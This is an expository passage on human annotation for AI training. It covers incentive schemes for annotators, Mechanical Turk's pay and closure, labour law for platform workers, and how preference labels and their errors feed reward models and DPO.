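Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh suggested another approach in 2013 for workers who each do several tasks. It rewards two workers for agreeing on the same task, then subtracts an amount based on how often their answers to different tasks match, so workers who agree only because they always give the same answer gain nothing.

For example, two annotators label photographs, half of which show a dog. The requester pays each of them 10 cents if they agree on a photograph they both labelled. It then takes one other photograph from each annotator's work and deducts 10 cents if the labels on those two photographs match. The table gives the average results, assuming careful annotators are right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes.

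| What the annotators do | Agree on the same photograph | Agree on different photographs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both look carefully | 68% | 50% | 1.8 cents |
| Both always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One looks carefully, one always says "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both say "yes" if the photograph is wider than it is tall | 100% | 50% | 5 cents |

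Under this scheme, an annotator who always answers "yes" earns nothing, though the same strategy would earn the full 10 cents if the requester paid for agreement alone. An annotator who expects a careful partner also has a reason to look carefully.

The last row, which assumes that half the photographs are wide, shows the remaining weakness. Annotators who answer by the photograph's shape always agree on the same photograph but only half the time on different ones, so they earn more than twice as much as careful annotators, even though they never look for a dog. They may not even need to agree on a cue beforehand if one easy cue is obvious to everyone.

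Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that comparing workers' answers with one another can't solve this problem if the workers can coordinate on a cue that takes little effort to observe. They recommend having a trusted person check a few answers and paying a flat rate for the rest. With many of the peer-prediction rules they studied, the trusted person had to check more answers than without the rule.

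### Do people respond as predicted?

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Xi Alice Gao, Andrew Mao and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk to play a peer-prediction game. In each of many rounds, players received private information and chose what to report. Their pay depended on one another's reports, in a way that made honest reporting one of several stable outcomes. Players often learned to coordinate on reports unrelated to their information. When their pay didn't depend on one another's reports, most told the truth. Lying took no more effort than honesty in this game, so the experiment doesn't show whether such payments help when honest answers require work.

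In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested 14 incentive schemes on people answering questions about a website. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) gives the main results. Workers with no special incentive averaged 2.08 correct answers. The Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers worked best, each raising the average by almost half a correct answer. Purely social incentives had no measurable effect.

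Both successful schemes made workers think about how other people would answer, which may have helped by itself. Ho and colleagues note that the performance bonuses in this experiment were only 3 cents on top of 30, so workers seem unlikely to have carefully calculated how to earn them.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec also used the truth serum in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some of the psychologists that honest answers would lead to larger donations to charity. In that group, 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. The respondents had to trust that the scoring rewarded honesty, so the promise may have influenced their answers more than the formula did.

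### Bonuses for preference comparisons

Preference comparisons rarely have known answers, so a developer can't easily pay for accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, also point out that a developer can't judge an annotator by the quality of the finished model, because many people's choices went into training it. They model an annotator as someone who considers a fraction η of the comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The developer wants to measure η and pay for it.

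One way to check an annotator's effort is to have an expert repeat some of the comparisons. This works badly when the choice is close. Suppose 70 percent of careful people, experts included, prefer the first of two outputs. A careful annotator will then agree with the expert 58 percent of the time. If the annotator is careful on only 80 percent of comparisons and guesses on the rest, the rate falls to 56.4 percent. By a standard approximation, the expert would have to repeat about 10,000 comparisons like this to tell the two kinds of annotator apart with a 5 percent chance of error either way.

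Real data sets contain some clearer choices, but Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of the four they examined, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator. If each annotator does about 1,000 a week, a developer that can pay experts to check that many might as well have the experts do the annotation.

Liu and colleagues propose repeating items instead. If a careful annotator makes the same choice both times in 95 percent of cases, someone who is careful on only 80 percent of comparisons will do so in 86 percent. About 110 repeats are then enough to distinguish the two. The method doesn't penalise annotators for unusual tastes, because it compares each annotator's choices only with their own earlier ones.

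Repeating a comparison, like repeating a yes-or-no question, doesn't catch people who are careless in a consistent way. Switching the order of the two outputs would expose an annotator who always picks the first, but not one who always picks the longer output or remembers their earlier choice.

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of paying for consistency: a fixed bonus for annotators who repeat enough of their choices, and pay that rises in proportion to the share they repeat. Both leave the developer worse off than if it could observe effort directly, because luck affects the result and annotators who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it. This loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n with proportional pay, where n is the number of repeated comparisons, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a fixed bonus. Going from 100 repeated comparisons to 400 therefore cuts the loss by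 75 percent with proportional pay and by about 56 percent with a bonus.

A fixed bonus does worse because it rewards extra effort mainly near the threshold, so someone comfortably above it has little reason to try harder. The result is mathematical, and Liu and colleagues illustrate it with simulations rather than experiments with annotators working under the two contracts. Ho and colleagues' findings suggest that paying for effort helps only when more effort changes the answer. If an annotator would make the same choice after ten seconds as after five minutes, paying for more care won't improve the data.

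### Annotators who want to steer the model

In Liu and colleagues' model, annotators care about money and effort. They may also care about how the trained AI system behaves, which would give them a reason to misreport their preferences even if honesty takes no effort.

Suppose three annotators want a model's replies to be 100, 200 and 300 words long, and the developer uses the average of what they report. If all three are honest, the replies will be 200 words long. If the third annotator claims to want 600 words, the average becomes 300, which is the length that annotator wanted.

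*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under several existing RLHF methods. One is MaxMin-RLHF, which chooses the behaviour that is best for whoever benefits least. In the paper's example, there are two annotators and two behaviours. The first behaviour is worth 0.5 to each annotator, and the second is worth 0.75 to one and 0.375 to the other. If both annotators are honest, the method chooses the first behaviour, because 0.5 is more than 0.375. But the annotator who prefers the second can exaggerate, for instance by making choices that imply the first is worth nothing to them. The worst outcome under the first behaviour then appears to be 0, so the method chooses the second, and that annotator gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

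Using the median would prevent this in the reply-length example. The median of 100, 200 and 300 words is 200, and it stays at 200 if the third annotator claims to want 600. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a training method based on the same principle. However, the median ignores how strongly people feel. If two annotators slightly prefer short replies and a third badly needs long ones, the replies will be short. The paper proves that some such trade-off is unavoidable. With k annotators, any method that removes the incentive to lie will, in the worst case, do k times worse for the group than the best possible behaviour.

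Liu and colleagues summarise a different approach that Hao and Duan took in 2024. The developer works with the same annotators over many rounds and tries to learn who is most accurate, so it can rely on that person more. This requires later evidence of who was right, which may not exist for matters of taste.

These proofs assume that annotators know how the developer will combine their answers and can predict the effect of a lie. A contractor whose choices are a tiny part of a large data set has little influence and probably little interest in the outcome. Misreporting is more plausible when a few people supply most of the data or when a group with a shared aim coordinates its answers. Paying for consistency wouldn't stop them, because someone who always favours the same side will repeat their choices when the developer checks.

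## Who does the work, and on what terms

Pay is only one of the terms on which people label data. Platforms and contractors also decide who can get the work, how workers can lose it and whether they can dispute a decision.

### From open marketplaces to hired experts

On Mechanical Turk, anyone whose account Amazon approved could look for tasks, and each requester had to work out whom to trust. Newer firms do more of this vetting themselves. Prolific, founded in 2014, keeps a panel of people whose identities it has checked. It began by supplying participants for academic research and now also recruits people for AI work. It requires customers to pay at least a minimum hourly rate, which was $8 in 2025.

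When a developer hires a managed contractor, the developer supplies data and guidelines, and the contractor recruits, trains and supervises the annotators. Sama employs annotators in offices in East Africa. Scale AI and Surge AI recruit freelancers through websites called Outlier and DataAnnotation, so annotators may deal with a different brand from the one the developer hired. Contractors also learn a lot about what their clients are building. After Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025, some of Meta's rivals moved their work elsewhere.

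Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals for AI developers. Their tasks include reviewing a model's work and demonstrating how they would approach a problem, according to Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers and reports that it lost Meta as a customer because of a data breach in the spring. Mercor still raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, which its co-founder announced in November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

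Foody also writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts. Far fewer have work at any one time. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reported in April that Mercor places tens of thousands of people in part-time contracts. Even 100,000 contracts would cover only 2 percent of the network.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported. On 25 August, news broke that the platform would close permanently on 30 September. Amazon said in a banner on the site that it regularly evaluated its services and had made the decision "following an assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* found no further explanation from the company.

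Workers who heard at once had about five weeks' notice that Mechanical Turk was closing. Kauffman writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that only a fraction of them saw the banner announcing the closure, and that most of those she encountered learned the news from one another. Amazon's email arrived two days later. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the last finished tasks, after which Amazon approved the rest automatically (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

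According to The Next Web, Krista Pawloski, who began working on the platform in 2008, attributes its decline partly to Amazon, which put fewer resources into improving the service while competitors arrived and many workers left for them. Doubts about the data had also grown because workers were using language models to do the tasks. Some people still worked on the platform nearly full time, and some insurance and travel companies had to find a replacement quickly.

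It is hard to estimate how many people lost income. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers, but this wasn't a recent count of active ones. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis estimated in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018) that the platform had more than 100,000 available workers, with over 2,000 active at any time.

### What an hour of work pays

Mechanical Turk paid workers by the task, so their hourly earnings depended partly on unpaid time. Suppose someone spends an hour on 60 ten-cent tasks, 20 minutes looking for work and ten minutes on a task that turns out to be broken. If the requester rejects six of the 60 answers, the worker earns $5.40 for an hour and a half, or $3.60 an hour, although the requester may think the task pays $6 an hour.

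Hara, Adams and colleagues measured workers' pay in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018). They had records of 3.8 million tasks from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser extension that tracked their work. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The exact figures depend on how one counts the time workers spend searching for tasks, doing work that requesters reject, and starting tasks they don't submit. Workers who installed the extension may also differ from those who didn't.

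Hara and colleagues found that the average requester paid more than $11 an hour. Median earnings were much lower, at $2 an hour, because low-paying requesters posted much more of the work. For example, suppose nine requesters pay $12 an hour and post ten hours of work each, while a tenth pays $2 and posts 1,000 hours. The average requester pays $11, but 92 percent of the hours pay $2. Most requesters can therefore pay fairly while most workers earn very little.

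Other platforms also rely on unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, a job that pays $6 per paid hour pays about $4 per hour spent on the platform.

Working in an office spares people much of the unpaid searching for tasks but doesn't guarantee good pay. In 2023, Billy Perrigo of TIME investigated Sama's work for OpenAI in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. The annotators labelled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to help OpenAI train a system to detect such material. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Perrigo gives the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time as $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama a contract rate of $12.50 for each hour of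 work, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs. Four workers told Perrigo that the material had scarred them mentally. Sama ended the work eight months early.

Rates for experts are much higher. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* summarises a Bloomberg report on pay at Mercor and Surge in 2025, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives a more recent figure for lawyers. The table compares these with the earlier figures.

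| Work | Pay per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk tasks | About $2 | Median earnings, including some unpaid time |
| Sama's annotation in Kenya for OpenAI | $1.32–$2 | Take-home pay |
| Mercor contract roles, 2025 | $20–$185 | Advertised rate |
| Lawyers, 2026 | Up to $400 | Advertised rate |
| Start-up chief executives and investors at Surge, 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Highest rate offered |

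The gap is real but smaller than it looks in the table, because advertised rates leave out applications, unpaid training and the weeks between projects. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says she was "hired and fired on seven different projects" across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of workers for The Verge and found similar insecurity. According to Longreads, he also found that people with the right expertise and some luck could make decent money.

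### People behind an interface

Mechanical Turk requesters could keep the answers they rejected, and Amazon told workers that it did not determine whether requesters approved their work. Rejections went on a worker's record, but workers originally had no comparable record of how requesters behaved.

Lilly Irani and Six Silberman began building Turkopticon in 2008 as a class project. They had seen requesters celebrating how cheaply they could get work done, and wanted to draw attention to what Turkopticon's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls "the unaccountability of Mechanical Turk requesters". The browser extension let workers rate requesters on pay, speed of payment, fairness in judging work and communication. The ratings appeared beside each requester's tasks on Amazon's site.

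In *Turkopticon: Interrupting Worker Invisibility in Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2013), Irani and Silberman argue that human computation depended on keeping workers out of sight. Requesters who reach people through web forms and programming commands can feel that they are building technology rather than employing anyone. Barr and Cabrera had presented Mechanical Turk's similarity to a remote procedure call as a convenience, but Irani and Silberman argue that this convenience made working conditions easier to ignore. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also criticised the service for turning people into software components, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026).

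The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri extended this criticism to other platforms in their 2019 book, *Ghost Work*. In one of their examples, a ride-hailing driver has shaved off his beard, and an automatic identity check can't match his selfie to the photograph on file. The software sends both pictures to a worker in India, who has to decide quickly whether they show the same man. If she gets it wrong, he can't work that day. He doesn't know she exists, and neither can ask the other a question.

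Workers may not know who they are working for. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an article from the magazine In These Times, Pawloski recalls a day spent saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times for a requester that used a pseudonym. Other jobs exposed workers to images of beheadings. Pawloski says one of her favourite jobs was helping to find brick kilns in satellite pictures to track child labour.

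Turkopticon grew from a rating tool into a workers' organisation, a change Irani's *Turkopticon* traces up to 2024. Pawloski says it collected more than half a million reviews of requesters and in recent years helped over 1,000 workers overturn mistaken suspensions. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reports that hundreds of workers lost access in May 2024, probably because of a fault in Amazon's payment system.

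Hidden workers are easier to neglect, but visibility alone does not protect them. Sama's annotators, for example, worked in an office under managers who knew what they were reading. Workers' bargaining power and the buyer's budget probably affect how workers are treated at least as much as the interface does.

### Flexible work and low barriers

Mechanical Turk was useful to people who could not take an ordinary job. Kauffman began using it in 2015, after a serious illness forced her to work from home. Pawloski started during maternity leave. After losing her job, she worked on the platform full time because she could also look after her son, who has special needs. Neither had to pass an interview or move house.

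Yin, Suri and Gray tested how much workers value this freedom in *Running Out of Time* (2018). Workers who had more control over when they did a task completed more work of similar quality. In a second experiment, workers were willing to give up a significant amount of pay for that control. Workers may therefore accept low pay partly because they want flexibility. But the results also show that platforms could have offered more of it, since tight deadlines on individual tasks took much of it away. Kauffman rejects the idea that she freely chose low pay, writing that she had "no meaningful choice".

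Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues wanted to improve crowd work while keeping its advantages. In *The Future of Crowd Work* (2013), they asked what it would take for people to want their own children to do it. They recommended career ladders from simple tasks to skilled ones, better communication between requesters and workers about task design, and opportunities to learn on the job.

Better-paid work has since become available, but people in lower-paid work have few ways to move into it. Mercor mostly recruits people who already have a profession, so years of accurate image labelling won't qualify someone to review legal advice. Hiring experts raises average pay without necessarily helping the people who did the earlier work.

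### How working conditions affect the data

Vetted panels can produce better data than an open marketplace. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer compared five sources of survey participants in *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023). People recruited through Prolific were more likely than Mechanical Turk workers to pass attention checks and follow instructions. A high-quality response cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk, because so many of Mechanical Turk's cheaper responses were unusable. The study doesn't show how much of the difference was due to vetting rather than pay or other conditions.

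The evidence on instructions is more direct. In *Prototype Tasks* (2017), Gaikwad and colleagues had workers try a few examples of a new task and comment on its design before the requester posted the rest, and the revised tasks produced better work than the originals. Feedback also helps after the job starts. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012), Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues asked workers to write product reviews. Workers who received feedback from an expert or assessed their own reviews wrote better ones than workers who did neither. Some work that looks careless therefore comes from confusion that a requester could fix.

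Rejection has mixed effects. Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment suggested that some risk of losing pay makes people try harder. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2017), Hata, Krishna and colleagues varied the accuracy needed for acceptance in a longer job. Workers above the threshold carried on as before, and those below it left instead of improving. Over a long job, rejection may therefore affect who stays more than how they work.

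Unfair rejections can also drive away careful workers. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues analysed workers' comments for *Taking a HIT* (2016) and found that workers tried to avoid unclear tasks and requesters they didn't trust. This is evidence about who takes the work, not about the quality of the answers. Annotators who can't appeal may also give conventional answers to stay safe. If a requester rejects answers that differ from the majority, annotators have the same incentive as the diners whom a website paid to match one another's reviews. Whether this has distorted preference data in practice is still disputed.

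Paying by the piece gives people a reason to hurry. An annotator who earns 50 cents per comparison makes $6 an hour by spending five minutes on each and $15 by spending two. Mason and Watts's word-search experiment showed that the unit of payment can affect quality, but it did not involve judging AI outputs. Production targets can create similar pressure without piece rates. The workers Perrigo interviewed said they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. At 250, they would have had just over two minutes for each, and some were more than 1,000 words long. Sama disputed this and put the number at 70, but neither figure measures how many labels were wrong.

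Difallah and colleagues estimated that half of any group of Mechanical Turk workers would leave the platform within 12 to 18 months. A developer who repeats an annotation project after two years may therefore be asking mostly different people, so a change in the answers need not mean that anyone's opinion has changed.

Losing experienced workers may matter less for simple tasks than one would expect. Hata and colleagues examined nine million annotations and found that people's accuracy hardly changed over weeks or months of the same work. They could predict a worker's long-term quality from the first five tasks. So when a good worker leaves, the main loss is the effort of finding another, rather than years of accumulated skill. This may not apply to work with long guidelines and many exceptions, which take time to learn. Moving annotators between projects every few weeks plausibly harms that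 kind of work, but there is much less evidence for this than for the claim that clear instructions improve answers.

### Legal protection

Platforms usually treat annotators as independent contractors, who generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or protection against dismissal. In US courts, workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, arguing that they were legally employees. Kauffman notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for protecting data workers.

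The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains. The directive also gives workers a right to information about the automated systems that manage them. They can contest significant decisions and have a human review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

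The Next Web reports that the law covers microtask platforms, but the presumption of employment may help some annotators more than others. A contractor whose platform sets the method, tracks the hours and monitors productivity has a good argument for being an employee, while someone who picks occasional tasks from many requesters has a weaker one. The right to review applies to decisions that automated systems make or support, so it's unclear whether it would cover a requester's personal decision to reject an answer.

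EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) found in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, counted four countries that had done so in time. Most of the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU therefore don't yet have the full protection their governments agreed to.

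The directive applies only to work that people do in the EU. An annotator in Nairobi depends on Kenyan law, even if the client is a European company. In 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators who had worked for the contractor Sama to pursue cases against Meta in Kenyan courts. The cases concern social media moderation, but they matter to annotators because they test whether workers can sue the foreign company that buys a contractor's services.

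An international treaty could eventually protect more of these workers. In June 2026, the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty that ITF's *Historic victory for platform workers* describes as the first binding international labour standard for platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) called it a major step towards protecting millions of people. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and they must then change their laws to comply where necessary.

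## How preference labels become a training signal

An annotator who compares two outputs tells the developer only which one they prefer, but the developer needs a score for each output because RLHF trains a language model to write outputs that score highly. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that relates choices to scores. Developers can also use it to calculate how wrong labels affect the scores.

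### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each output has a reward, and that people choose the output with the higher reward more often as the gap between the two grows. If d is the reward of output A minus the reward of output B, the probability that someone prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This is the logistic function. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90 percent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score does not change it.

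The formula also assumes that the outputs fit on a single scale, so no set of scores can match circular majorities like those in the example of sorting New York sights.

To fit a reward model, the developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole data set is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and putting a minus sign in front turns the task into minimising a loss, which is what training software does. The loss for one comparison is therefore

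−log [1 / (1 + e^(−d))],

where d is now the score of the output the annotator chose minus the score of the one they rejected. If the reward model already favours the chosen output by 2.2 points, the loss is 0.1. If it favours the rejected output by 2.2 points, the loss is 2.3. The size of the correction is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite choice, so a surprising label moves the scores nine times as much as an expected one in this example. That is useful when the label is right and harmful when it is a mistake.

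*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this loss to train OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to general requests. To collect comparisons faster, the second team had annotators rank between four and nine outputs at a time. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 comparisons, but these are far from independent. When the team shuffled the comparisons into one data set, the reward model fitted the training examples too closely and predicted new choices less well. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together solved the problem.

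*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, tested how well the formula fits people's real choices. In comparisons of helpfulness, the score gaps predicted those choices accurately. Higher scores were less trustworthy, which is a problem because reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards outputs with high scores.

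### The same labels without a reward model

Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can change the language model. The training objective is the reward minus a penalty, β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the new model gives to an output, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that the best model under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀e^(r/β), where r is the reward. Rearranging this gives

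r = β log(π/π₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The developer can therefore put β log(π/π₀) into the loss in place of a score and train the language model directly on the annotators' choices. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips a stage of training, but it uses the same labels and formula, so wrong labels affect it too.

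### Random errors and errors in one direction

Suppose 90 percent of careful annotators would prefer output A to output B, but one label in five is flipped at random, perhaps because someone clicked the wrong button. The share of labels that favour A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent. The estimated reward gap falls from about 2.2 to about 1.05.

The table compares random flips with errors that all favour B. In both cases, one label in five is wrong.

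| True preference for A | True reward gap | Gap with random flips | Gap if all errors favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 1.32 |

Random flips shrink the gap but don't reverse it unless they affect more than half the labels. More labels help the developer tell which output is better, but they don't undo the shrinking. With this many flips, a close comparison needs about 2.8 times as many labels as it would without them. Large gaps shrink more than small ones, and no gap can exceed 1.39, however strong the true preference, so the reward model can't easily separate a mediocre output from a disastrous one. Lowering β could offset an even reduction in all the gaps, but it wouldn't restore the difference between large gaps and very large ones.

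When annotators' errors mostly favour the worse output, it can score higher, as in the first row of the table. Collecting more labels then only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues found that their annotators often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. They had told annotators that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. If annotators favour such links across many comparisons, the reward model learns to score replies with links higher, and reinforcement learning produces more of them. A shared preference for long replies can make replies longer in the same way.

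### How laboratories chose and checked annotators

Stiennon and colleagues made many comparisons themselves before writing instructions for annotators. They then hired people through a freelancing site and two labelling firms, gave them paid training, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Annotators earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed. Before reading a Reddit post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that were easy to miss after reading the post.

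On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. After discussing a comparison, researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time. This suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had overlooked something, though people may also give way in a discussion.

Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote replies to delicate requests, and the researchers looked for roughly 75 percent agreement with their own answers on the first two tasks. The contractors they hired agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for a second group from the same suppliers who took no screening test. Screening didn't obviously make contractors more consistent with each other, and choosing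 people who agree with the researchers may select people who make the same mistakes as the researchers.

The annotators' choices also depended on their instructions. They put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same careful person could therefore have made opposite choices about the same two outputs at different stages.

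Anthropic's team took a lighter approach to selecting workers. They invited Mechanical Turk workers to talk with their models, then reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 percent of the data. They judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. Bai and colleagues later found that workers agreed with researchers only about 63 percent of the time. Open-ended conversations are probably harder to compare than short summaries, so the selection method may not explain the whole difference from OpenAI's figures. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as one would expect if pooling many choices cancelled out some of the workers' random mistakes.

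A laboratory can also raise agreement between annotators by changing the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65 percent of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety each separately, agreement rose to 69.00 percent for helpfulness and 66.53 percent for safety.

### What recent projects disclose

Reports on leading commercial models can be brief about this work. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, for example, covers crowd workers in less than a page. Public data sets come with more detail.

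*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA data set of more than 40,000 comparisons made by over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Scientific questions went to people with relevant degrees, and programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair of outputs on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a language model.

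The data set scores 0.89 for agreement on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more heavily. But Wang and colleagues calculated the score after keeping only the three closest answers for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart. If two of five annotators prefer the second output and three prefer the first, this procedure can drop the two dissenters and record close agreement among the rest.

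Such filtering can raise measured agreement substantially. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team removed unreliable annotators and kept the three closest ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which studied disagreement, reports a kappa of 0.389 for comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for another data set. The high score for HelpSteer3 therefore measures agreement among the labels that remained, and is little evidence of how often two annotators agreed before filtering.

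The labels were still useful. Reward models trained on them scored 82.4 percent on one standard test and 73.7 percent on another, about ten points above the previous best. The specialist annotators, the filtering and the choice of underlying model could all have contributed.

The firm that supplied the annotators may also have affected the answers. Scale AI's annotators often gave strong preferences, while those from Translated, who handled languages other than English, more often called one output only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may have trained their annotators differently, or that the outputs in other languages were closer in quality.

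Experts disagree too. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. The team had kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the choice harder. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life.

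People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same output 68.0 percent of the time. They did so 73.9 percent of the time when their first preference had been strong and 58.6 percent when it had been slight. These figures are rough because they come from only 75 repeated comparisons.

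They still matter for Liu and colleagues' proposal to pay annotators for consistency. The earlier estimate of about 110 repeats assumed that careful annotators make the same choice again 95 percent of the time. If they do so only 68 percent of the time, the same calculation gives about 1,900 repeats.

### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate of 73 percent sounds poor, but it doesn't mean that annotators are wrong 27 percent of the time. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and two annotators are each right with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

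a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p, and assuming that annotators do better than chance, gives

p = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2.

Agreement of 73 percent implies that each annotator is right about 84 percent of the time. The table applies the formula to several projects, including *LegalRewardBench* (2026). Its annotators followed a detailed scoring guide for legal questions, and the team rechecked 5 percent of the comparisons.

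| Annotators | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 62% | 74% |
| Lv and colleagues, experts | 71% | 83% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | 72% | 83% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened group | 73% | 84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened group | 77% | 87% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | About 80% | 89% |

These accuracies are too high if annotators make the same mistakes. If people want different things from a reply, there may be no right answer to measure accuracy against.

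Stiennon and colleagues' data offer a partial check on the assumption that annotators make mistakes independently. Single annotators agreed with researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority vote of three annotators agreed with them 77 percent of the time. If everyone, including the researchers, were independently right 83 percent of the time, the majority vote would agree with a researcher about 78 percent of the time, close to the observed 77 percent. If everyone had instead agreed on the easy comparisons and guessed at random on the rest, voting would not have raised agreement with researchers. The check can't detect mistakes that annotators and researchers shared.

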